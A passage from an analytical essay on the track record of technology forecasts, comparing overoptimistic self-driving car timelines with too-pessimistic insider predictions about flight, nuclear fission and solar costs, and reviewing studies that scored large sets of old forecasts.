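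In late 2017, Waymo said it would start a commercial driverless service around Phoenix within a few months, SupplyChainBrain reported. In March 2018, it announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it said could serve a million trips a day. The cars were to come from the first two years of production, so the target date was about 2022.

### What happened

Waymo opened its Phoenix service in December 2018, but with employees behind the wheel. It began offering driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. Cruise, which GM had bought to build its robotaxis, started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at first only at night and in part of the city.

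Several of the others dropped out. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, which was developing their driverless system, in October 2022, and Ford never put the promised vehicle into service. A year later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. By then Cruise had driven more than five million driverless miles, but GM cited the "considerable time and expense required to scale a robotaxi business", according to S&P Global.

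Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began running cars without this employee in January 2026, and by November it was doing so in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though it still used safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The services are real, but much smaller than the forecasts:

- Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million it had suggested in 2018. Its more recent target was a million a week by the end of 2026, and it was about halfway there in the autumn.
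- At the same rate, Waymo provides about 26 million rides a year. Lyft had forecast a billion on its own network by 2025.
- Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas in early December 2026, about 0.2% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020.

The insiders were right about safety, at least where the cars operate. Brin expected them to be "far safer than human-driven cars". Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and Sataua reports that the company estimates its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), also found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would usually report to the police.

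### Scoring Brin's five years

Someone who wants to defend or attack Brin has plenty of choice. The table scores his forecast against four different events, first with the five years that the Mountain View Voice reported and then with Chea's decade:

| Event | Date | Actual wait | Lag ratio (5 years) | Lag ratio (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blind man rides alone in a Google car in Austin | October 2015 | 3.1 years | 0.6 | 0.3 |
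| The public can take driverless rides around Phoenix | October 2020 | 8.0 years | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Anyone can take one in San Francisco | June 2024 | 11.8 years | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A car can drive itself anywhere a person could | Not yet | 14.2 years so far | at least 2.8 | at least 1.4 |

Even with the horizon fixed at five years, the ratio varies almost fivefold depending on which event counts as fulfilling the prediction. Counting the Austin ride is too generous, because one invited passenger isn't "people", and using the last row is too harsh, because Brin never said the cars would go everywhere. Phoenix fits his words most naturally, so the fairest ratio is about 1.6. But if only the Associated Press had quoted him, the same event would make him two years early.

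A similar test can apply to the other forecasts. Under the loose definition, a forecast comes true once the company lets the public ride in at least one city with none of its staff in the car. The strict definition requires the scale, location or degree of autonomy that the forecaster described or implied.

| Forecast | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | 1.6 | at least 2.8 |
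| Urmson, 2015 | 1.2 | at least 2.6 |
| Musk, 2015 | 5.0 | at least 5.5 |
| Ford, 2016 | at least 1.9 | at least 1.9 |
| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides | does not apply | at least 2.0 |
| GM, 2017 | 2.2 | at least 4.3 |
| Musk, 2019 | 4.0 | at least 4.5 |

The definition matters a lot for Google's people and GM but hardly at all for Musk, because even Tesla's limited service arrived so late. The ratios for Ford and Lyft probably make their forecasts look better than they were. Neither company still has a self-driving programme of the kind it promised, so their forecasts look more like failures than delays.

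Musk kept making the forecast almost every year. He repeated the two-year estimate six months after he first gave it (Fortune, 2016). He promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help by the end of 2017. In November 2018 he expected full self-driving "next year" (Dennin, *Tesla Autonomy Day*), and he said much the same every year from 2019 to 2023.

If Tesla's first unmonitored rides in Austin count as success for the whole series, Musk's forecasts from December 2015, November 2018 and January 2021 have lag ratios of 5.0, 6.3 and 5.4, respectively. In October 2024, he said that unsupervised driving would start in Texas and California in 2025. The ratio for Texas is about 1.05, so someone who scored only this last forecast would conclude that Musk is excellent at predicting timing.

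### Why the demonstrations came so early

By 2012 Google's cars had driven more than 300,000 miles, and a governor could ride to a press conference in one. Such demonstrations test whether a car can handle ordinary driving, but a service also has to handle rare, strange events. The hard part was still ahead, although it seemed reasonable at the time to think it was over.

If a car makes a serious mistake once every *M* miles on average, then

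chance of a flawless trip of *m* miles = e^(−*m*/*M*)

A hypothetical self-driving car that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles on average has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one. A fleet of these cars giving half a million five-mile rides a week would make about 2,500 serious mistakes a week.

Improvement also gets harder over time because engineers fix the common problems first. Suppose the remaining failures come from 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which turns up once in a million miles. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 miles, but solving one removes only 0.1% of the failures. The engineers also have to find these situations. A fleet would meet about 26% of them in 300,000 miles and 95% in three million. If each turned up once in ten million miles, the fleet would meet only 3% in 300,000 miles.

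GM's "current rate of change" was a poor guide. GM had seen what it called "exponential levels of improvement" over 18 months, but a company that is still fixing common problems will improve quickly, and its rate of improvement is weak evidence of how many rare ones are left.

Urmson said that human drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, while a self-driving system makes roughly 1,000 decisions per mile. To match people, the system can make only one disastrous decision in about 100 million. As an example of what engineers can't plan for, he described a Google car that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road, and slowed down and handled the situation.

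Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) describes how freeways, which experts had expected to be the easiest roads for self-driving cars, are proving among the hardest. Part of the reason may be that slowing down, a good response to many surprises on a city street, can itself be dangerous on a freeway. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025. A year later the state barred its driverless cars from them after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused freeway rides in all its cities.

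In 2012, Brin said that Google's software required the human to take over in construction zones. By 2015, Urmson was showing audiences how a car steered around traffic cones. Cars could handle most construction zones within a few years, but getting them to handle nearly all has taken more than a decade.

Proving that a car is safe takes a long time as well. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Urmson put annual road deaths at 33,000, or about one for every 90 million miles. If a fleet drives *m* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below 3/*m* per mile. So a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it was less deadly than human drivers, and any death would raise the requirement. Waymo reached that mileage in mid-2026. Reimer cautions that its software and vehicles keep changing, so the early miles may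 not reflect how safe the present cars are.

### Engineers and executives

Some engineers warned about this at the time. Urmson argued in 2015 that improving driver assistance until it became self-driving was like practising jumping in the hope of learning to fly. In 2016 he said the wait might be three years or 30, because the cars would arrive in easy places long before difficult ones. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to level 5. Fields repeated Ford's 2021 date the same month, although he promised only level 4.

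Musk knew that rare situations were the obstacle to self-driving cars, and he explained this about as well as any engineer, but he greatly underestimated how long they would take to handle. In the interview where he promised complete autonomy in two years, he told Korosec, "Demoware is easy; production software is hard." He was dismissing George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. Musk said that Hotz's 2,000 lines of code couldn't cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth", and that the job needed thousands of people for two years.

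Tesla's own figures should have made Musk doubt his idea that drivers could soon stop paying attention. In July 2016 the company wrote that worldwide regulatory approval would need about 6 billion miles of driving, and that its fleet was collecting just over 3 million a day. At that rate it would take about five and a half years. The fleet was growing, which would shorten the wait, and Musk did allow regulators at least an extra year.

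Ford's mistake came partly from its engineers. Raj Nair, the chief technical officer, told Durbin that they couldn't find a way to keep drivers alert in a car that mostly drove itself, so they decided to remove the driver. Google had good evidence of the same problem. When it lent its cars to 100 employees in 2013, one of them, traveling at 65 miles an hour, turned around to get a laptop and a cable out of a bag and charge a phone. Removing the driver solved that problem, but the car then had to handle rare situations by itself, so it had to be far better before Ford could launch it. Dillon Blake, a transport consultant, compared Ford's choice to going "all in" in Las Vegas, because a company that advances in steps can make corrections along the way.

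The executives' caveats were often more accurate than their dates. Fortune (2017) reported that Ammann told investors safety would be "the deciding factor" in when GM removed the driver, but the headlines gave only the 2019 date. In 2015, Google hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020, without saying how widely, and the Phoenix service just about met that deadline.

Engineers' warnings are also easier to remember now that they have turned out to be right. Urmson still hoped that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. His wide range was the better forecast, because passengers in Phoenix could take driverless rides about four and a half years after he gave it, but people in most American towns still can't.

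## Flight, nuclear energy and solar power, where insiders expected too little

Insiders have also predicted that advances would come much later than they did. The best-known examples come from powered flight and nuclear energy, and surveys of solar power experts contain the same error. People have exaggerated some of the older remarks in retelling them, so it's worth checking what the speakers said.

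### Wilbur Wright's 50 years

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, he confessed in his speech that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years", and added that he had avoided making predictions ever since. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903, which gives a lag ratio of about 0.05.

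Hardly anyone was closer to the problem of flight than Wilbur Wright. But the only evidence for his prediction is his own memory of a private remark, which he recounted seven years later at a celebration of his success. He also kept building aircraft, so he can't have believed it very firmly.

The engineer Octave Chanute's introduction to a lecture Wright gave in 1901, published in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), makes the remark more believable. Chanute saw only "some hope" that people would eventually fly, "for some limited purposes at least". He said that engines had become much lighter, with steam engines down to 10 pounds per horsepower, and that the important problem left was stability. He was right about the problem, and Wright solved enough of it to fly within about two years.

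An ordinary average gives too little weight to ratios as small as Wright's. His forecast was wrong by a factor of 20 (a ratio of 0.05), and Simon and Newell's chess forecast was wrong by a factor of 4 in the other direction (a ratio of 4). The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, treats both directions equally and is about 0.45. The ordinary mean is about 2, which would wrongly suggest that a typical forecaster expects breakthroughs in half the time they take.

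### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Whether he was wrong depends on which report you read. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as dismissing the idea "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which was true. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cabled report printed two days later in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, leaves out that qualification. A 1939 biography quotes him as saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale, which was false. Much later, Edward Teller told Web of Stories that Rutherford had called the believers "complete fools" and had repeated the point for 20 minutes or more.

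Rutherford had good reasons to doubt the method he knew. In 1932 two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton started with a million electronvolts, then

energy spent ÷ energy released = (100 million × 1 million) ÷ 17 million ≈ 6 million.

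No likely improvement to the machine would have closed that gap. Rutherford thought neutrons might provide an answer. In a lecture in January 1936, the year before he died, he said that they opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy.

Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal of using nuclear energy seemed to get more remote as knowledge advanced. A few weeks earlier, in his Nobel Prize speech, Frédéric Joliot-Curie had predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions. Like Rutherford, both were nuclear physicists, but none of the three was then trying to build a source of power.

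Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had never worked on nuclei, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. As he later told it, he was crossing a London street when he realised that some element might release two neutrons each time it absorbed one. Each of those could split another nucleus, so the reaction would supply its own projectiles and Rutherford's six-million-fold loss would no longer matter. If *k* neutrons from each split go on to cause another, then

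splits in the *n*th generation = *kⁿ*,

and the reaction keeps going as long as *k* is at least 1.

Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. He tried beryllium and indium, and neither did. He had been the most hopeful person in the field, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons turned partly into barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. In January, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

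### Fermi's ten per cent

By early 1939 Szilard was in New York, urging other physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". This account comes from Szilard's reminiscences, so the wording may not be exact.

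Fermi, unlike Rutherford, was an insider on this exact problem and had thought of the chain reaction independently. His forecast has no lag ratio because he gave no date. Its Brier score is 0.81, which is poor, but a single case can't show that he judged the odds badly. He took the possibility seriously enough to test it. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia University had detected the extra neutrons. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, his team started the first nuclear reactor, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

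Physicists remained cautious at first after fission was discovered. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought a weapon was so far off that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. It took six and a half years. Even Szilard told the banker Lewis Strauss in January 1939 that nuclear power probably wouldn't pay. In the 1950s Strauss, by then in charge of American atomic energy, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", so opinion in the field had gone from too pessimistic to too optimistic in less than 20 years.

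### What solar experts expected in 2007

Solar power provides a better test than these anecdotes because researchers asked groups of experts for numerical forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (Curtright, Morgan and Keith, 2008) reports a 2007 survey of 18 specialists from companies, universities and a national laboratory on the future price of solar modules, meaning the panels without wiring or installation. Large buyers at the time paid around $3.50 per watt of capacity.

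The researchers originally planned to ask about a target of $0.30 per watt, roughly what solar would need to compete as a bulk source of electricity. The first respondents said this was "way too low", so the researchers added an easier target of $1.20. All 18 experts gave at least a 70% chance that some kind of module would reach $1.20 by 2030. Only seven thought $0.30 was more likely than not by 2030, and only ten by 2050.

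By 2025 a complete large solar plant cost an average of about $0.50 per watt, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). That is about $0.35 in 2007 dollars, and modules make up less than half of it. The harder target was therefore met at least five years before 2030. The eight experts who gave it no better than even odds by 2050 in effect predicted a wait of 43 years or more. The wait was at most 18 years, so their lag ratio is 0.42 or less.

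People selling solar power also underestimated how far its price would fall. In 2004 an American solar industry association published a roadmap predicting that complete systems would cost $2.33 per watt by 2030, assuming generous research funding and incentives. The actual price in 2025 was less than a quarter of that. The roadmap is evidence against the view that insiders always exaggerate to attract money.

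Curtright and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by testing whether experts were more optimistic about the designs they knew best, and found no clear trend. They also found that many of the experts knew little about how solar fits into a power system. These experts worked on the device and were outside the industry that would make it cheap.

### Experts against trend lines

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison between insiders' judgment and simple extrapolation. It uses surveys from 2007 to 2016 in which specialists gave a best guess and a range for future costs. Six technologies had both a survey and a later cost to check it against: solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water. The researchers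 also forecast each technology's cost with four statistical models, starting from various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

The models used one of two rules. Moore's law, in this context, means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which comes from the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright and not from the brothers, links cost to experience:

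cost = *a* × (total units ever produced)^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to past data. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. When production grows at a steady rate, the two rules predict the same curve.

The experts and the models both gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts had been too sure of themselves as well as too pessimistic. The models were also too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models always do better than experts, since the study tested few technologies over ten years at most and some experts'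 ranges did include the actual cost.

Wind energy costs also fell much further between 2015 and 2020 than specialists had expected, according to Wiser and colleagues (2021) in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. In a new survey, specialists predicted costs for 2050 that were about half those predicted five years earlier.

Energy modellers, most of whom don't build solar panels, have also been slow to adjust. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviewed 40 studies containing 150 scenarios. In most of the scenarios, a large solar plant in 2050 costs between $0.16 and $0.63 per watt, a range that already included the cost in 2025. The modellers' estimates of how much cost falls with each doubling were often reasonable, but they allowed for too few doublings. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, someone who expects two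 doublings in a decade predicts a fall of 36%, but five doublings would bring a fall of 67%.

How many doublings happen depends heavily on governments. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* notes that official baseline projections assume existing policies, whereas many governments went on to do more for renewables. The 1976 fusion planners made the opposite mistake and assumed funding that never came. In both fields, politics rather than technology caused part of the error.

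Fear of embarrassment may also keep experts' forecasts too low. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Woodwell Climate (2026) puts the fall in solar prices over the past decade at 14% a year, which compounds to 78%.

Forecasts based on past trends can also be too optimistic. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) used data up to 2009 to project that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) put the actual cost at 4.4 cents, unchanged from the year before. The 2013 projection used data for home systems, which usually cost more than the large plants that dominate IRENA's figure, so the projected decline was probably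 too steep for home systems.

Forecasters can ask experts about a technology's design, which they know better than its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers then project its costs from how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues tried this on solar, onshore wind and concentrating solar power in 2024, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

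### What separates these cases from fusion and the assembler

Three explanations seem plausible, but each fits only some of the cases:

| Possible explanation | Flight | Fission | Solar | Fusion and the assembler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discovery removed the main obstacle | No | Yes | No | No |
| Makers sold many units at steadily falling cost | No | No | Yes | No |
| The public expected little | Yes | No | Partly | No |

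One explanation is that a discovery changed what experts thought was possible. This fits fission, where one experiment overturned the calculation that had made Rutherford sceptical. It fits flight and solar power less well, because the Wrights needed better wings and controls but no new physics, and solar panels got cheap without any comparable surprise. The explanation is also hard to use in advance. In November 1938 nobody could have named the discovery that was a month away, and a forecaster waiting for a similar discovery in fusion would have been waiting since the 1950s. It is more useful once the discovery has been made. Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible when he first heard of it, then saw the evidence and was talking about bombs within minutes. A generalist who kept discounting physicists in 1939 because of their earlier false hopes would have missed that the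 evidence had changed.

A cost trend explains solar well. A factory makes millions of nearly identical modules, so its engineers get many chances to improve them, and forecasters get a long series of prices to extrapolate. Nobody has sold a fusion power plant or an assembler, so neither has such a series. Fusion did have a steady trend in plasma performance, but it stalled when governments stopped paying for larger machines. However, solar panels already worked in 2007, and the experts were predicting how cheap they would become. Their success is only indirect evidence of how well experts can predict when something will first exist.

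If nobody expects much of a technology, experts have little to gain from promising a date. That was true of flight in 1901, when even Chanute spoke only of limited purposes, but not of atomic energy. After the lithium experiment of 1932, a newspaper imagined the end of "irksome manual labour", and Badash and colleagues think irritation at such speculation probably provoked Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Public excitement may therefore push some insiders towards doubt. The speaker's audience might matter more than the public's mood. Wright was talking to his brother and the solar experts answered anonymously, whereas the leaders of self-driving car companies were addressing customers and investors. However, the solar industry's roadmap doesn't fit that explanation either.

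### These examples are hand-picked too

Lists of pessimists who were proved wrong are selective in the same way as lists of failed promises. People remember Wright's 50-year forecast because he flew two years later, but nobody collects the remarks of engineers who correctly said their idea was decades away. People also tell these stories to make a point. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, retells the exchange about Fermi's 10% estimate. An equally true story about Bhabha's fusion forecast would give the opposite impression.

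Meng and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because they chose technologies by whether data existed, not by how the forecasts turned out. But all six are energy technologies over the same few years, when many governments were supporting clean power, so they count as fewer than six independent tests. Experts and modellers have also expected too much of some energy technologies. Modellers who overestimated solar's costs were too optimistic about its rivals, according to RenewEconomy, and experts in the XPT were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

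Even so, one sound case is enough to refute the claim that insiders always predict breakthroughs too early. It also shows that lengthening every predicted wait by the same factor can make forecasts worse. Someone who had doubled the waits predicted by the eight most doubtful solar experts, as the fusion record might suggest, would have expected $0.30 modules no earlier than 2093.

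## What large samples of old technology forecasts show

A few researchers have scored whole sets of old technology forecasts, such as every prediction on a list in a 1967 book, instead of picking out famous failures. The success rates they found for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, partly because they defined success differently. Most of the forecasters they scored weren't making predictions about their own fields.

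### A hundred innovations by 2000

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Kahn was known for his work on nuclear strategy, and the list ranges from lasers to human hibernation, so the two were not specialists in most of the fields it covers.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed all 100 forecasts. He asked eight people with experience across the sciences to rate each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The highest-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

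Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that they meant roughly what they said. Their book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list likelier than that. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance, their average Brier score was

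0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

Someone who gave every item 50% would have scored 0.25.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in the other fields. Albright suggests this was because computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The same kind of trend made solar costs easier to extrapolate than specialists expected.

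### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found the same difference between fields but a much higher success rate. It took 81 statements about ground warfare in about 2020 from five works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of a group of Army officers, and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements for accuracy, giving partial credit to those that were partly true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

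This high score depends on a generous test. A technology counted as available if any developed country had it on sale, in experimental use or as a tested prototype. By that test, the single ride in Austin in 2015 would fulfil Sergey Brin's forecast for self-driving cars. The score also depends on which statements count as correct. Accuracy is 81% if every statement that was at least half true counts, and 89% if pointing to a promising line of research is enough. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, offer "76% or better" as a reason for NATO to use such forecasts in managing research.

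Part of the difference between fields comes from disagreement among the forecasters. The worst category, weapons fired at visible targets, averaged 0.50. One of its nine statements is that aircraft will carry lasers able to shoot down other aircraft, and another is that no ground or air vehicle will carry laser weapons. Two more contradict each other in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most two of these four statements could be true, however well the forecasters understood the technology.

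### Scoring the date as well

Albright's panel and the Army scientists mostly checked whether a technology existed by the forecast deadline. They counted a forecast as correct even if the technology arrived 20 years early, so they could identify forecasts that were too optimistic but rarely ones that were too cautious.

Analysts at a consultancy now called Bryce Space and Technology counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. The rule therefore allows a lag ratio (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait) between 0.7 and 1.3.

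They first applied the rule in 2011 to 300 technology forecasts, in work for the US Department of Defense, and extended the work in 2012. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of the longer ones.

The later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covers only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. For it, Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their analytical rigour, nearly all published between 1964 and 1990. One contained no forecasts of its own. From the other 16, the analysts extracted 769 forecasts, of which 761 were clear enough to assess. They could establish what happened for 435, and about 35% of those succeeded.

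In this sample, long-range forecasts did no worse than shorter ones, with success rates of 36% beyond 20 years and 34% at ten years. But the scoring rule allows a wider margin for distant dates. A ten-year forecast counts as a success if the event falls within a seven-year window, while the window for a 30-year forecast is 19 years. Similar success rates therefore don't mean that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

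Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time in the later study, compared with 14% for long-range forecasts in the earlier one. The same firm applied the same rule in both studies, so a base rate from either one depends heavily on which documents the analysts read.

The table compares fields within each study. The percentages in different studies aren't comparable, because the tests differ.

| Study | Field | Success |
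|---|---|---|
| Albright | Computers and communication | about 80% |
| Albright | Other fields | under about 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | Information technologies | 87% |
| Kott and Perconti | Physical technologies | 65% |
| Mullins | Demographics | 41% |
| Mullins | Natural resources | 40% |
| Mullins | Technology | 37% |
| Mullins | Energy | 31% |
| Mullins | Environment | 29% |
| Mullins | Economy | 19% |

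The success of computing forecasts does not necessarily mean that AI insiders forecast well. Albright's explanation for that success applies where a forecaster can extend a trend to the event in question. Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980 was also a computing forecast, but he had no measured trend that led to human-level AI.

### Early and late errors

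Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. But the calculation includes only events that have happened, so it covers just 236 of the 423 forecasts. Most of the other 187 were presumably too early, if their events ever happen at all.

The effect is clearest for the 58 forecasts that came from expert judgment. The analysts found that 19 of the predicted events had happened, the median one six years sooner than predicted, and recorded no occurrence for the other 39. Judged by the 19 alone, the experts look too cautious, but if the other 39 are mostly late or failed forecasts, about two thirds of the experts' predictions were too hopeful.

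### Experts and other sources

The study also sorts forecasts by how people made them. Leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, the results were:

| Method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without much data | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
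| Expert judgment | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. This assumes that the guesser picks a wait of 1 to 36 years at random, and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A 15-year guess counts as correct if the event happens within a ten-year window, so its chance of success is 10 ÷ 59, or 17%. Averaging over all possible guesses gives 21%.

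Expert judgment scored below the 21% expected from guessing, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Mullins takes this as evidence that experts beat guessing, but failing to prove that they did worse doesn't show that they did better. However, the 21% is probably too high because it assumes that every event eventually happens. If only 56% do, as in this sample, a guesser would succeed about 12% of the time. The experts could have been slightly better or slightly worse than guessing.

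The expert forecasts were clearly worse than the trend forecasts, but nearly all of them came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Many of the trend forecasts concerned population, which changes slowly and is therefore easier to predict, so the difference in accuracy partly reflects the difficulty of the questions. The result agrees with the finding that simple models predicted energy costs better than specialists did, but it's weaker evidence because those models and specialists were forecasting the same costs.

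### Why the percentages are hard to interpret

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the later Bryce study for Open Philanthropy, thinks it's hard to learn much from any of these exercises. Four of his objections matter most here.

Vague wording makes some old forecasts hard to score. The RAND report predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. RAND's panel also expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The analysts recorded the weapon as arriving 42 years early, though they suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. It is one of 12 extreme errors that they left out of their statistics, and in five of the 12 the event came before the forecast. Such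 misreadings probably make some forecasters, perhaps including RAND's experts, look worse than they were.

A 35% success rate is reasonable if forecasters gave each event a 40% chance, but very poor if they were 90% sure. The Bryce analysts treated "likely", "probably" and "will" as the same prediction, and Kott and Perconti removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Readers can therefore count the failures in both studies, but can't tell how overconfident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener are the exception because they stated their confidence.

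We can't say whether 76% is impressive without knowing how hard the questions were. Predicting in 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, for example, was much easier than predicting hibernation. Kott and Perconti describe one small study that allows a rough check. In 1981 its participants considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Tossing a coin for each would do that well only about one time in 20.

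The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities. Some of his questions to political experts were about events 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. So the samples that cover decades tend to have vague wording and no probabilities.

### People who rate themselves as experts

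A Delphi survey questions a panel in repeated rounds and usually shows its members a summary of the earlier answers. If respondents rate their own knowledge, researchers can compare forecasts from people who know more and less about the same technology. Everyone answers the same questions, so differences in question difficulty don't distort the comparison.

Tichy's working paper *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), published in a journal in 2004, compared people's optimism with how they rated their own knowledge in a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The more highly people rated their knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. Their optimism was greatest about whether an innovation would be realised,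 how innovative it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it.

Tichy attributes the optimism to experts' involvement in their subject and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it. The gap was larger for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in how organisations work, which fits the second cause. When the technical problem is small, most of the delay comes from persuading people, paying for the change and reorganising, which a technical specialist may know little about.

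The surveys themselves may have encouraged optimism. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* describes *Delphi Austria*, the project behind the 1998 survey, as a search for research priorities and for areas where Austria might lead within 15 years. Someone whose company worked in one of those areas had a reason to make it sound promising. People who are enthusiastic about a technology may also overrate their knowledge of it, although Tichy considers self-rating an acceptable way to choose experts.

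The main difficulty is that Tichy could compare the experts with other respondents but mostly not yet with what happened, because the Austrian survey looked ahead to about 2013. "Optimistic" here means more hopeful than the rest of the panel, who may have been too gloomy. In the 2007 solar survey, the specialists were too pessimistic, so a less hopeful group would have done worse. The correlation also shows only the direction in which to discount experts' forecasts, not by how many years. Tichy advises mixing top specialists with less specialised people rather than leaving the specialists out.

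### Insiders in these samples

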